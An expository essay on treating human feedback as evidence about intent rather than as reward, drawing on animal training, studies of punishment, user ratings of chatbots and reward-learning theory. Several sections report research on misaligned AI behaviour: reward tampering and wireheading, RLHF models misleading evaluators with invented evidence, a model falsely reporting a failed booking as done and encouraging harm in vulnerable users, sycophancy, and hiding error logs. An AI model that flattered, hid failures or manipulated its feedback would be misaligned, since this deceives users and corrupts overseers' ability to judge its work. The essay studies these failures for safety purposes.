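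Many trainers used rewards as hints. While Sophie was facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on it. The recipe never called for leaving either one there, so the reward made sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. Eight trainers gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

A learner that applies feedback only to past actions will misinterpret a reward meant as a hint about the next one. If Sophie has just turned toward the shelf, Q-learning credits the reward to the turn, while TAMER would spread it over her last few actions. A learner that treats feedback as evidence could make better use of the hint, but only if its model of the human allows for feedback about future actions.

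The trainers were also encouraging, even early on, and almost 70% of their rewards were positive. Several said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers may also have felt she was ignoring criticism, because she didn't visibly react to it. The researchers proposed letting her undo her last action after a negative signal.

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as the session went on, as Cobot's users did. Trainers said they had gradually realized that their feedback was working, even when Sophie showed no immediate response. Many also stopped rewarding particular objects because they noticed that it made no difference. The algorithm treated those rewards like any others.

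So trainers adapt to a learner when they can see what it responds to. This may be consistent with what Ho and colleagues found, because it is easier to notice that a control does nothing than to work out that praise for good steps is keeping a dog out of the house. The MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page recommends that the learner help trainers by showing what it is about to do, for example by looking at an object first.

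All but one of the trainers taught Sophie to bake the cake, even though she was maximizing their feedback. Her fairly low discount factor probably helped. The recipe may have helped too, because Sophie can't take the eggs back out of the batter, whereas a dog can always walk back down a path.

### What learners make of punishment

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that people should interpret feedback from a teacher as a message. In one example, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't care for them at first, but he keeps writing them after the mentor has stopped reading his work. A learner who only wanted praise would drop the habit when the praise ended, just as an animal stops visiting a place where it no longer finds honey. Allen has taken the praise as information about good writing, which is still useful after the praise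 ends.

Punishment gives a clearer test, because a harmless punishment has no value as a deterrent. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments*, Ho and colleagues studied only teachers. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues ran four experiments on how people understand punishment. People expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily looked for a message in the punishment, and they expected the offender to learn more when the message was easier to work out.

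Mott and Solomon (2025) studied punishments aimed either at an action or at the person, including cases where the recipient mistook one kind for the other. In those cases, participants predicted the recipient's future behavior from the mistaken belief rather than the actual punishment. Both sets of experiments measured what people expect punishment to do, so they are better evidence about how people choose punishments than about how well those punishments work.

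Praise can even be bad news to a learner, and criticism good news. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research on this praise/criticism paradox. Learners who thought the teacher didn't know their ability took praise as good news and criticism as bad news, while those who thought the teacher did know it took them the other way round. For example, a teacher who warmly praises a student for an easy sum may not have expected the student to manage it. An algorithm that treats every positive number as approval cannot represent this reversal.

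People also learn about an authority from how it punishes. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, asked 358 people to read about invented societies in which an authority caught someone doing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing". The authority then did nothing or punished the person mildly or harshly. If the story described the authority as caring about justice, readers took punishment as a sign that the act was wrong, and harsher punishment as a sign that it was worse. Punishment changed their view of the act significantly less if the story described the authority as not particularly concerned with justice. Readers who already knew that the act was harmless concluded from the punishment that the authority was biased against the person.

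Radkani and colleagues predicted these judgments with a model in which the reader uses Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the act and the authority together. Similarly, a dog on the two-tile path that doesn't know whether its owner is fair or bad-tempered should treat a scolding as evidence about both its own step and the owner's temper. I-SABL does a simple version of this when it infers a trainer's habits along with the target policy.

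These studies were all about people. Ho and colleagues think real children and dogs probably interpret feedback as messages too, because otherwise the teaching habits they observed would make people very bad at raising either. This argument is indirect, and they leave open whether parents create reward cycles that their children learn to exploit.

### How people rate and correct language models

Few people who use language models press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users of Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, rated fewer than 2% of the reports it wrote. The researchers measured success by clicks on links, which were much more common and better predicted whether someone would return. But clicks are only a loose guide to quality. Reports that a language model judged good had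 an average click rate of 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for those it judged poor.

People who rate AI responses tend to rate them positively. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, found that about 76% of the ratings sampled from October 2024 were thumbs-up, as were 73% from November. The study warns that these users chose to give ratings and that their conversations may not be typical.

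The balance of praise and blame looks quite different in what people type. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured the sentiment of developers' messages to Cider Chat, a coding assistant. About 7% were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral, and the rest had no score. The most negative included messages like "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" The comparison with the Claude ratings is rough because the products and users differ, but it suggests that the balance depends heavily on how people give feedback. The study offers a plausible explanation for the complaints, that users often have to say what is wrong to get a better answer but gain nothing from giving a compliment.

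A typed complaint is thus closer to an instruction than to a punishment, because the user wants this reply fixed and may not be thinking about the model's future behavior. When users type mainly to complain, the lack of a complaint is weak evidence that the reply was good enough. A missing thumbs-up is almost no evidence about the reply's quality when nearly everyone ignores the rating buttons.

Complaints contain information about quality. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. But training on such feedback improved performance on MT-Bench and not on a harder benchmark. A strong model that used the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer didn't necessarily do better than one that simply wrote a new answer. The researchers also had to assume that each comment was about the latest reply, although users sometimes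 go back to an earlier one.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) takes a more favorable view of user feedback. It compares revisions guided by a user's feedback with revisions based only on the conversation. This comparison is useful because a complaint adds little if a model could have found the same fault by rereading its own answer.

One way to deal with the noise is to discard most of it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a model to judge whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Only clear verdicts get a score, from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for an exactly right one. The method ignores thanks for effort, sarcasm, hedging, settling for an answer and moving on without comment. This avoids treating politeness as approval, but it loses whatever a learner like I-SABL could infer from a particular user's silences.

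Designers can also help people give clearer feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) compared ChatGPT with FeedbackGPT, a version with aids for giving feedback. With the aids, people gave more feedback and related it more closely to their goals. They also had to work harder, and they rated their productivity almost the same (3.65 with the aids and 3.63 without).

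## Whether inferring intent removes the incentive to manipulate feedback

A chatbot can get more thumbs-ups by giving better answers or by flattering its users. If it treats a thumbs-up as reward, it has an incentive to do whichever is easier. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that treating feedback as evidence removes this incentive. On his account, a reward signal provides information about how much real reward the learner has earned but has no value of its own. A learner that seized control of the signal would gain nothing and would lose its means of finding out how well it was doing. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) posted online, Russell describes the signal as a human action that "provides information not reward" and adds that this avoids wireheading, the usual name for a learner taking over its own reward signal.

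### A letter and a compliment

Suppose an AI assistant has drafted a letter and thinks the draft is as likely to be good as bad. Its user praises 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, praise raises the assistant's belief that the draft is good to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

and criticism lowers it to 0.11.

The assistant could also compliment the user, which makes praise 90% likely whether the draft is good or bad. If the assistant's model of the user includes this effect, praise leaves its belief that the draft is good at 0.50. If the model omits the effect, praise raises that belief to 0.82 as before, because the assistant mistakes the effect of its compliment for evidence about the draft.

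The belief matters because it affects what the assistant does next. Suppose a good letter is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the assistant can instead send a standard letter worth 0.7. It keeps its draft only if it is more than 70% sure that the draft is good.

| Assistant | Chance of praise | Value according to its later beliefs | Actual average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't flatter | 55% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
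| Flatters and allows for it | 90% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Flatters and doesn't allow for it | 90% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

An assistant that maximized praise would flatter, because flattery raises its chance of praise from 55% to 90%. Russell's argument holds for an assistant that accounts for the effect of compliments on feedback. Flattery lowers that assistant's average payoff by 0.07, because it can no longer tell when to send the standard letter.

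The last row is a problem for the argument. This assistant keeps bad drafts and believes that it is doing better than an honest assistant. Whether it would flatter on purpose depends on how it plans. If it also plans with the faulty human model, it doesn't foresee that compliments bring praise, so it has no reason to give them. But flattery looks like the best plan available (0.81 against 0.77) if the assistant has noticed that compliments bring praise, still ignores compliments when it interprets praise, and judges plans by the beliefs it will hold afterwards.

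A learner that treats feedback as evidence must also take into account everything it knows about its own influence on that feedback. Everitt and Hutter (2016) designed a learner that uses its reward signal to learn what is valuable, but they still had to constrain its actions to remove the incentive to wirehead.

### Reward tampering

Flattering a rater is a mild case of reward tampering, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines as a learner inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The learner might change the reward function, either by rewriting the function's code or by influencing the feedback that trains it. Or it might corrupt the function's inputs, like a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

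Everitt and colleagues study these incentives with diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. A learner can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path runs through the feedback. If the learner instead tries to satisfy the person's actual goal, its reward depends on that goal, which it can't change. Feedback still affects the reward, but only by changing what the learner decides to do later, so the learner's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

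A small grid world shows how much the design matters. The learner can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks and penalizing diamonds. If the learner visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two tiles also switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1 when the learner stands on them.

| What the learner maximizes | What the best policy does |
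|---|---|
| Whatever reward it receives | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Its current reward function, planning for the effect of later changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, ignoring the effect of later changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| The user's actual goal, with the user's correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

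The learner in the second row has no incentive to tamper, but it protects its mistaken reward function from correction. The learner that treats feedback as evidence seeks out the correction, provided it knows the user is trustworthy.

This result assumes that the feedback does not directly change the world, that it carries no information about how the world works, and that the person does not care about the feedback for its own sake. If a thumbs-up also caused a website to recommend the reply to other people, the first assumption would fail, because the learner could then seek the thumbs-up for its effects.

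Even where the assumptions hold, seeking more informative feedback can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn their preferences. They also warn that the designer has to supply the human model, because the learner never observes the true goal and so can't check the model against it. A model that assumes the user pursues a goal more or less rationally doesn't describe feedback the learner has tampered with, as happens with the assistant in the last row of the letter table.

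### Learning processes that a learner can rig

Honest evidence has a property that gives a test for this problem. Before the user responds, the assistant that doesn't flatter expects praise 55% of the time and criticism 45% of the time. Its average belief afterwards will be

0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.11 = 0.50

which is the belief it started with. It can expect to learn something, but it can't expect to learn that its draft is good. If it flatters and ignores the effect, the average becomes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.75, so by choosing to flatter, it can push its own belief in the direction it likes.

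Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a learning process riggable. They study learners that work out their reward function while they are also maximizing it. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let R̄(h) be the average of the reward functions the learner considers possible after h, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if

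Σ P(h | π) × R̄(h), summed over all histories h

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point partway through. A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the learner merely finds out those facts. Bayesian learning with a correct human model meets the stricter condition, and every process that meets it is also unriggable.

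Their running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1, so the child would prefer to hear "banker". In the experiments, the child is a program on a small grid that starts closer to the father than to the mother and loses 0.1 reward with each step. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct. They compare the standard learner with one whose goal is fixed as whatever the mother would say if asked.

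| What the learner knows in advance | Learning process | What the standard learner does | Its true reward | Reward with the goal fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Walks to the mother for an answer it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
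| The parents agree, but on which answer is unknown | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying because the learner avoids a question whose answer it can predict perfectly. Until it hears the answer, it still counts as undecided, which earns it half of a banker's reward, and that is more than a doctor's full reward.

A learner can also manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white and tries to win for white, or plays black and tries to win for black. Before the toss, the program can reverse the goal it will get without changing which side it plays. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process remains unriggable. But the program should choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

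One fix is to have the learner estimate what the person would have said if it had not interfered. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If the agent is instead told to maximize the reward that the person would have written if nobody had turned the agent on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because what it writes is not evidence of what the person would have written.

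The repair has serious drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to guarantee that it can't be rigged has to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent of this kind may ignore a real correction if the person would not have made it in the imagined case. Engineers who expect to make mistakes may reasonably prefer a learner they can correct, even if it could in theory be rigged.

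### What training on approval has done

Language models usually have none of these safeguards. RLHF trains a policy to score well on predicted approval, and some developers have also trained on ratings from users. Experiments in 2024, on models that were small even then, showed how this can go wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the outputs were correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. One version of the question-answering model learned from a reward model based on people's judgments of similar answers, and the other from one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The programming model received a reward of 1 if its code passed the two easiest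 tests. This rule imitated how the evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

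Correctness barely improved. The question-answering models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable code with fewer of the errors people usually look for. This goes beyond over-optimization against a reward model, because the outputs also misled people who had taken no part in the training.

The time limits must have made the evaluators easier to mislead. But ordinary users are often in a hurry too, and nobody had tried to train a misleading model. Hadfield-Menell similarly argues that a system with a faulty objective can't detect the gap between the stated goal and the true one, so it can exploit the gap without trying to. Unintended deception may also be harder to detect. A method that examines a model's internal activity had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did no better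 than chance on these models.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. With training, the assistant began to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy-like conversations, it came to encourage drug use, theft and violence among users who rewarded such encouragement.

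The model learned to target users who were vulnerable in this way even when they made up only 2% of all users. It identified them from details of their background and gave everyone else sensible advice, so a test on typical users would have missed the problem. Mixing in ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behavior, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

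The simulated users followed the researchers' instructions, and the vulnerable ones had profiles implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users may be harder to tell apart. Williams and colleagues also call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group of manipulable raters, but much weaker evidence about how many such raters a real product has.

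On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

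The release process didn't catch this. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal that it tried too hard to please them. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

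More recent data suggest that the incentive to manipulate feedback remains. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of conversations with Claude, looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by emphatically confirming the user's suspicion that others were persecuting them. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion. The study didn't test the effect of training on these ratings, but a developer who rewarded thumbs-ups without correction would be rewarding some of the conversations most likely to mislead people.

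### Judges who see only part of what happened

In the booking task, even users who disliked flattery and wanted the truth could have rewarded a lie, because they couldn't see that the booking had failed. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF with judges who, like these users, see only part of what the model did and have to guess the rest.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the judge sees only a log. An empty log may mean that an installation failed silently or that the assistant never tried. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 2, a failure with an error message −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log hides a failure. The judge therefore values an empty log at 0.2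 × (−2) = −0.4.

| Policy | True average value | Average value as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.4 |

RLHF would select the policy that hides errors. Showing errors would look better to the judge only if the judge thought more than half of all empty logs hid a failure. In Lang and colleagues' small simulation of their own version, the learner stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

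They call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to another policy, if it makes judges overestimate its results by more on average and looks better to them overall. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy makes judges underestimate its work less but does the job worse. Their example is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. An assistant that filled the log with needless detail to prove that an installation had succeeded would do the same.

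Lang and colleagues prove that these faults are unavoidable in a broad class of cases. When what happened fully determines what the judge sees, a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The problem also affects DPO, which learns from the same choices without a separate reward model.

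If we treat feedback as evidence about intent, an obvious remedy is to give the learner a model of the human judge that includes what the judge saw and believed. This correction led to the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

The remaining failure is more serious for the view that feedback is evidence about intent, because it occurred even though the model of the human was correct. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The designer can therefore infer only an average value for the two cases from the judge's choices, which fit a user who hates suppressed errors just as well as one who loves them. More choices of the same kind would never distinguish these goals. The designer would need other evidence, such as a few expensive reviews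 in which the judge sees everything.

### When an assistant hides something to help

An assistance game, in which both players share the human's goal, removes the reward for looking good. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can reverse the behavior in the software example. The assistant installs a program that has a 50% chance of working and chooses whether to turn on logging. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the program works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user does nothing and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only when the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on logging, even though the log reveals its failures.

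But even an assistant that shares the user's goal can have a reason to hide information. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the user's software, and the user doesn't. If the assistant can't send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version the user picks will work.

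Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference at the level of the action from interference at the level of the whole policy. If the user doesn't know the assistant's rule, a shortened list contains less information than the full one, which is interference at the action level. If the user knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, the shortened list shows which versions are compatible, which the full list would not, so the user gains information at the policy level. The researchers prove that every assistance game of this kind has a best pair of policies with no interference at the policy level. Interference at the action level is sometimes unavoidable, but not if the assistant can freely tell the user what it knows.

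That proof assumes the human plays their part perfectly, which may require the human and assistant to share an odd private code. With more realistic people, the assistant has two further reasons to interfere.

One reason an assistant might manipulate feedback is to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers for a job, and both are built around ordinary processors. The assistant will have to choose computers for the user later, so it needs to know whether they generally prefer machines with graphics processors. It can learn this from the user's choice by making one of the two look like a graphics machine, but then the user is choosing between options that aren't both real. This is interference at the policy level too, and a learner that treats every choice as evidence has a reason to do it. If the user and the assistant can communicate freely, the assistant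 no longer has that reason.

The other reason to withhold information is to make a decision easier. Suppose a command has two options, a worse one worth 0 and a better one worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page tells the user which option is better and by how much. A summary tells the user only which is better, so the better option has an expected value of 4. A user who follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the manual, the user chooses correctly 73% of the time when 1 is at stake and almost always when 7 is, for an average of 3.86. With the summary, the user chooses correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. The gain is small, and it depends on people choosing this way.

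Emmons and colleagues also simulated an assistant that could hide some of five products from a shopper. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers, and the shopper could see only one of them. When the assistant knew nothing that the shopper didn't, hiding products only did harm. The more the assistant knew, the more useful hiding became, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also removed the shopper's information about it. With a shopper who chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which meant making the choice itself.

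Not all of this behavior is manipulation, but the assistant's good intentions don't excuse all of it either. A practical test is whether the behavior would still serve its purpose if the user knew about it. A user who knows the rule behind the shortened list can use the list better, and a summary works just as well when the reader knows it is a summary. Flattery fails the test because it stops working on a user who discounts it. Hiding errors also fails, because a judge who knew that the assistant always tried to install the software would read an empty log as a failure and would not approve. The invented choice between computers is a harder case because it may serve the user later. But it works only because the user believes what the screen shows, so asking a question would be better.

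In practice, few users know an assistant's rules, so even a helpful filter can mislead them. Someone who needed an old version for a different machine might conclude from the shortened list that it no longer existed. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For the list of versions, showing the number of hidden entries and a button to reveal them would be enough.

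## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

A learner that treats feedback as evidence needs a model of the human, because a scolding from a reliable owner is much stronger evidence than the same scolding from a bad-tempered one. The main objection to this approach is that the learner can't get such a model by watching the person, no matter how long it watches.

### Opposite goals, same behavior

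Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split every explanation of behavior into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. They show that any reward function fits any behavior if we are free to choose the planner.

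Suppose an owner gives a biscuit for every step forward and a scolding for every step back. All of these explanations fit:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses signals |
|---|---|
| The dog in the house | Gives the signals that best achieve this |
| The dog kept out of the house | Gives the signals that worst achieve this |
| To give exactly these signals, for their own sake | Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
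| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |

The perverse owner in the second row wants the opposite of what the sensible owner in the first row wants, but always chooses the worst action for getting it. The two reversals cancel, so both owners do the same thing. Watching them in another garden wouldn't help us tell them apart, because the perverse owner would choose the worst action there too.

Bayes' rule shows how this limits what the dog can learn. Suppose it starts out undecided between "the owner wants me indoors" and "the owner wants me outside". It is 95% sure that the owner is truthful rather than contrary, and expects either kind of owner to slip one time in ten. One scolding for stepping back raises its belief in the indoor goal from 50% to 86%. A thousand more signals in the same direction would raise that belief to 95%, the dog's initial confidence that the owner is truthful, but no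 further, because the signals alone can't distinguish a truthful owner from a contrary one with the opposite goal.

A learner can't rule out a perfectly perverse owner by preferring the simplest explanation, even though such an owner seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program for the sensible owner turns it into a program for the perverse one, so the two explanations are about equally simple.

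The explanations in the last two rows of the table may even be simpler than the true one. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behavior, and those two contain little else. The true explanation also has to separate what the person wanted from their mistakes. For example, researchers have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those buyers wanted would have to specify how much of each price was due to this bias.

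Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that true explanations are longer, and their arguments are mostly qualitative. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single character. But the problem of the two minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't get these from observation alone. People evidently have such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. For example, few of us would suspect a poor chess player of expertly trying to lose. The result doesn't make inferring goals hopeless, but it means a learner can't start with no view of human nature and get one from the data. The designer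 has to supply that view, and it will be at least slightly wrong.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Some uncertainty about goals doesn't affect what an agent should do. If the dog can't tell whether its arrival is worth 1 or 10 to the owner, it should still walk into the house. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) propose a general test in which ambiguity is a problem only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results when used.

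*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) applies the test to learners that infer a reward function from a person's behavior. It considers three common models of the person: a perfect decision-maker, a Boltzmann-rational decision-maker who makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward, and one who gives up some reward for more varied behavior. Under all three, the ambiguity is harmless if the model is correct and the learner stays in the same environment, because every reward function that fits the behavior has the same best policies.

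A person who makes mistakes can be more informative than a perfect one. Perfect behavior shows only which actions are best. A Boltzmann-rational person makes worse mistakes less often, so their mistakes also show how much worse the other actions are. The learner can then rank every policy, not just find the best one.

The guarantee fails when the environment changes. Suppose a robot watches someone walk home along an icy path. They reach the door 90% of the time and end up in a flowerbed the other 10%. They choose a path only by its average value. An average of 0.8 fits someone who values arriving at 1 and the flowerbed at −1, since 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. It also fits someone who values arriving at 0 and the flowerbed at 8. Both should take the path while the ice stays the same. If the ice gets worse and half of all walks end in the flowerbed, the path is worth 0 to the first person and 4 to the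 second.

With more extreme values, a much smaller change is enough. If arriving were worth −1,000 and the flowerbed 9,008, the average would again be 0.8, but it would jump to about 101 if the chance of slipping rose from 10% to 11%. This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that, however slightly the way the environment works changes, the learned reward may no longer lead to good behavior.

They also work out which errors in the human model are safe. The table shows their results for the Boltzmann model when the robot stays in the same environment.

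| What the designer gets wrong | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| How reliable the person is (β) | Still ranks all policies correctly |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most common | Still gives the right best policies |
| The person's discount factor, even slightly | Can be badly wrong |
| How the environment responds to actions, even slightly | Can be badly wrong |

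The model of a perfect decision-maker tolerates no errors at all.

A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor γ can misjudge what a person values. Suppose someone takes a biscuit worth 1 now instead of a cake worth 1.5 in three steps. If their γ is 0.8, that is the right choice, because the cake is worth only 1.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.77 now. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the cake is worth less than 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37, so it will wrongly choose something worth 1.4 over the cake. Research on human behavior suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor, so any fixed γ will be somewhat wrong.

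The cake error is modest, and the theorems describe worst cases. They show that some goals would lead a slightly mistaken learner far astray, but they allow goals as strange as valuing a flowerbed at 9,008. They also assume unlimited data. A learner with sensible beliefs about what people want would rarely consider such goals, but those beliefs are again an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

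### Options the person didn't have

In the reward-rational formula, feedback is a choice from a set of options, and the designer has to guess what was in the set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, which the shopper doesn't notice because its wrapper is dull. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

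Suppose the robot initially thinks the shopper is equally likely to want flashy packaging or good value, and that shoppers pick the packet that suits them nine times in ten. If it believes the shopper compared both packets before buying the flashy one, its belief that the shopper wants flashy packaging rises to 90%. If it knows the shopper saw only that packet, its belief should stay at 50%.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people who showed a robot routes across grids containing lava. Each person picked the best route from a limited set, but the robot assumed they had picked from a different set. The loss in the table is how much worse this robot did than one that knew the correct set. A negative loss means the mistake helped.

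| Robot's assumed set | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was 0 in every row, so the wrong set often didn't matter. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, including one of nearly 25. In one example, the person could choose between two poor routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set of options that left out the worse route and included several shorter, safer ones. The person's choice looked like the worst in that set, so the robot inferred that they wanted to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible.

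Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the case in the last row less likely. But the peanut robot had also assumed too many, so their advice reduces the danger without removing it. A designer gets a clearer warning when a person does something the robot's model had ruled out. The robot can then detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

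### Teaching and just walking

An assistance game gives people a reason to teach, so a robot might expect their behavior to be more informative than usual. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when that expectation is wrong. In its example, a robot tries to learn whether it may walk on the grass by watching a person walk to a destination. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking is equally likely to use either, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

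Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees the person use the pavement. A robot that expects ordinary walking raises its belief that grass is forbidden to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. A robot that expects teaching raises it to 100%. If the person was just walking, the second robot's certainty is unjustified, whereas if the person was teaching, the first robot has only learned less than it could have.

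Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. In any game where the person and the robot share a payoff, a robot that expects ordinary behavior does at least as well with a teacher as a robot that expects teaching does with an ordinary person. The proof starts from the definition of teaching, which is at least as good as ordinary behavior for a robot that expects ordinary behavior. That robot is also the best possible partner for an ordinary person, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with the same person.

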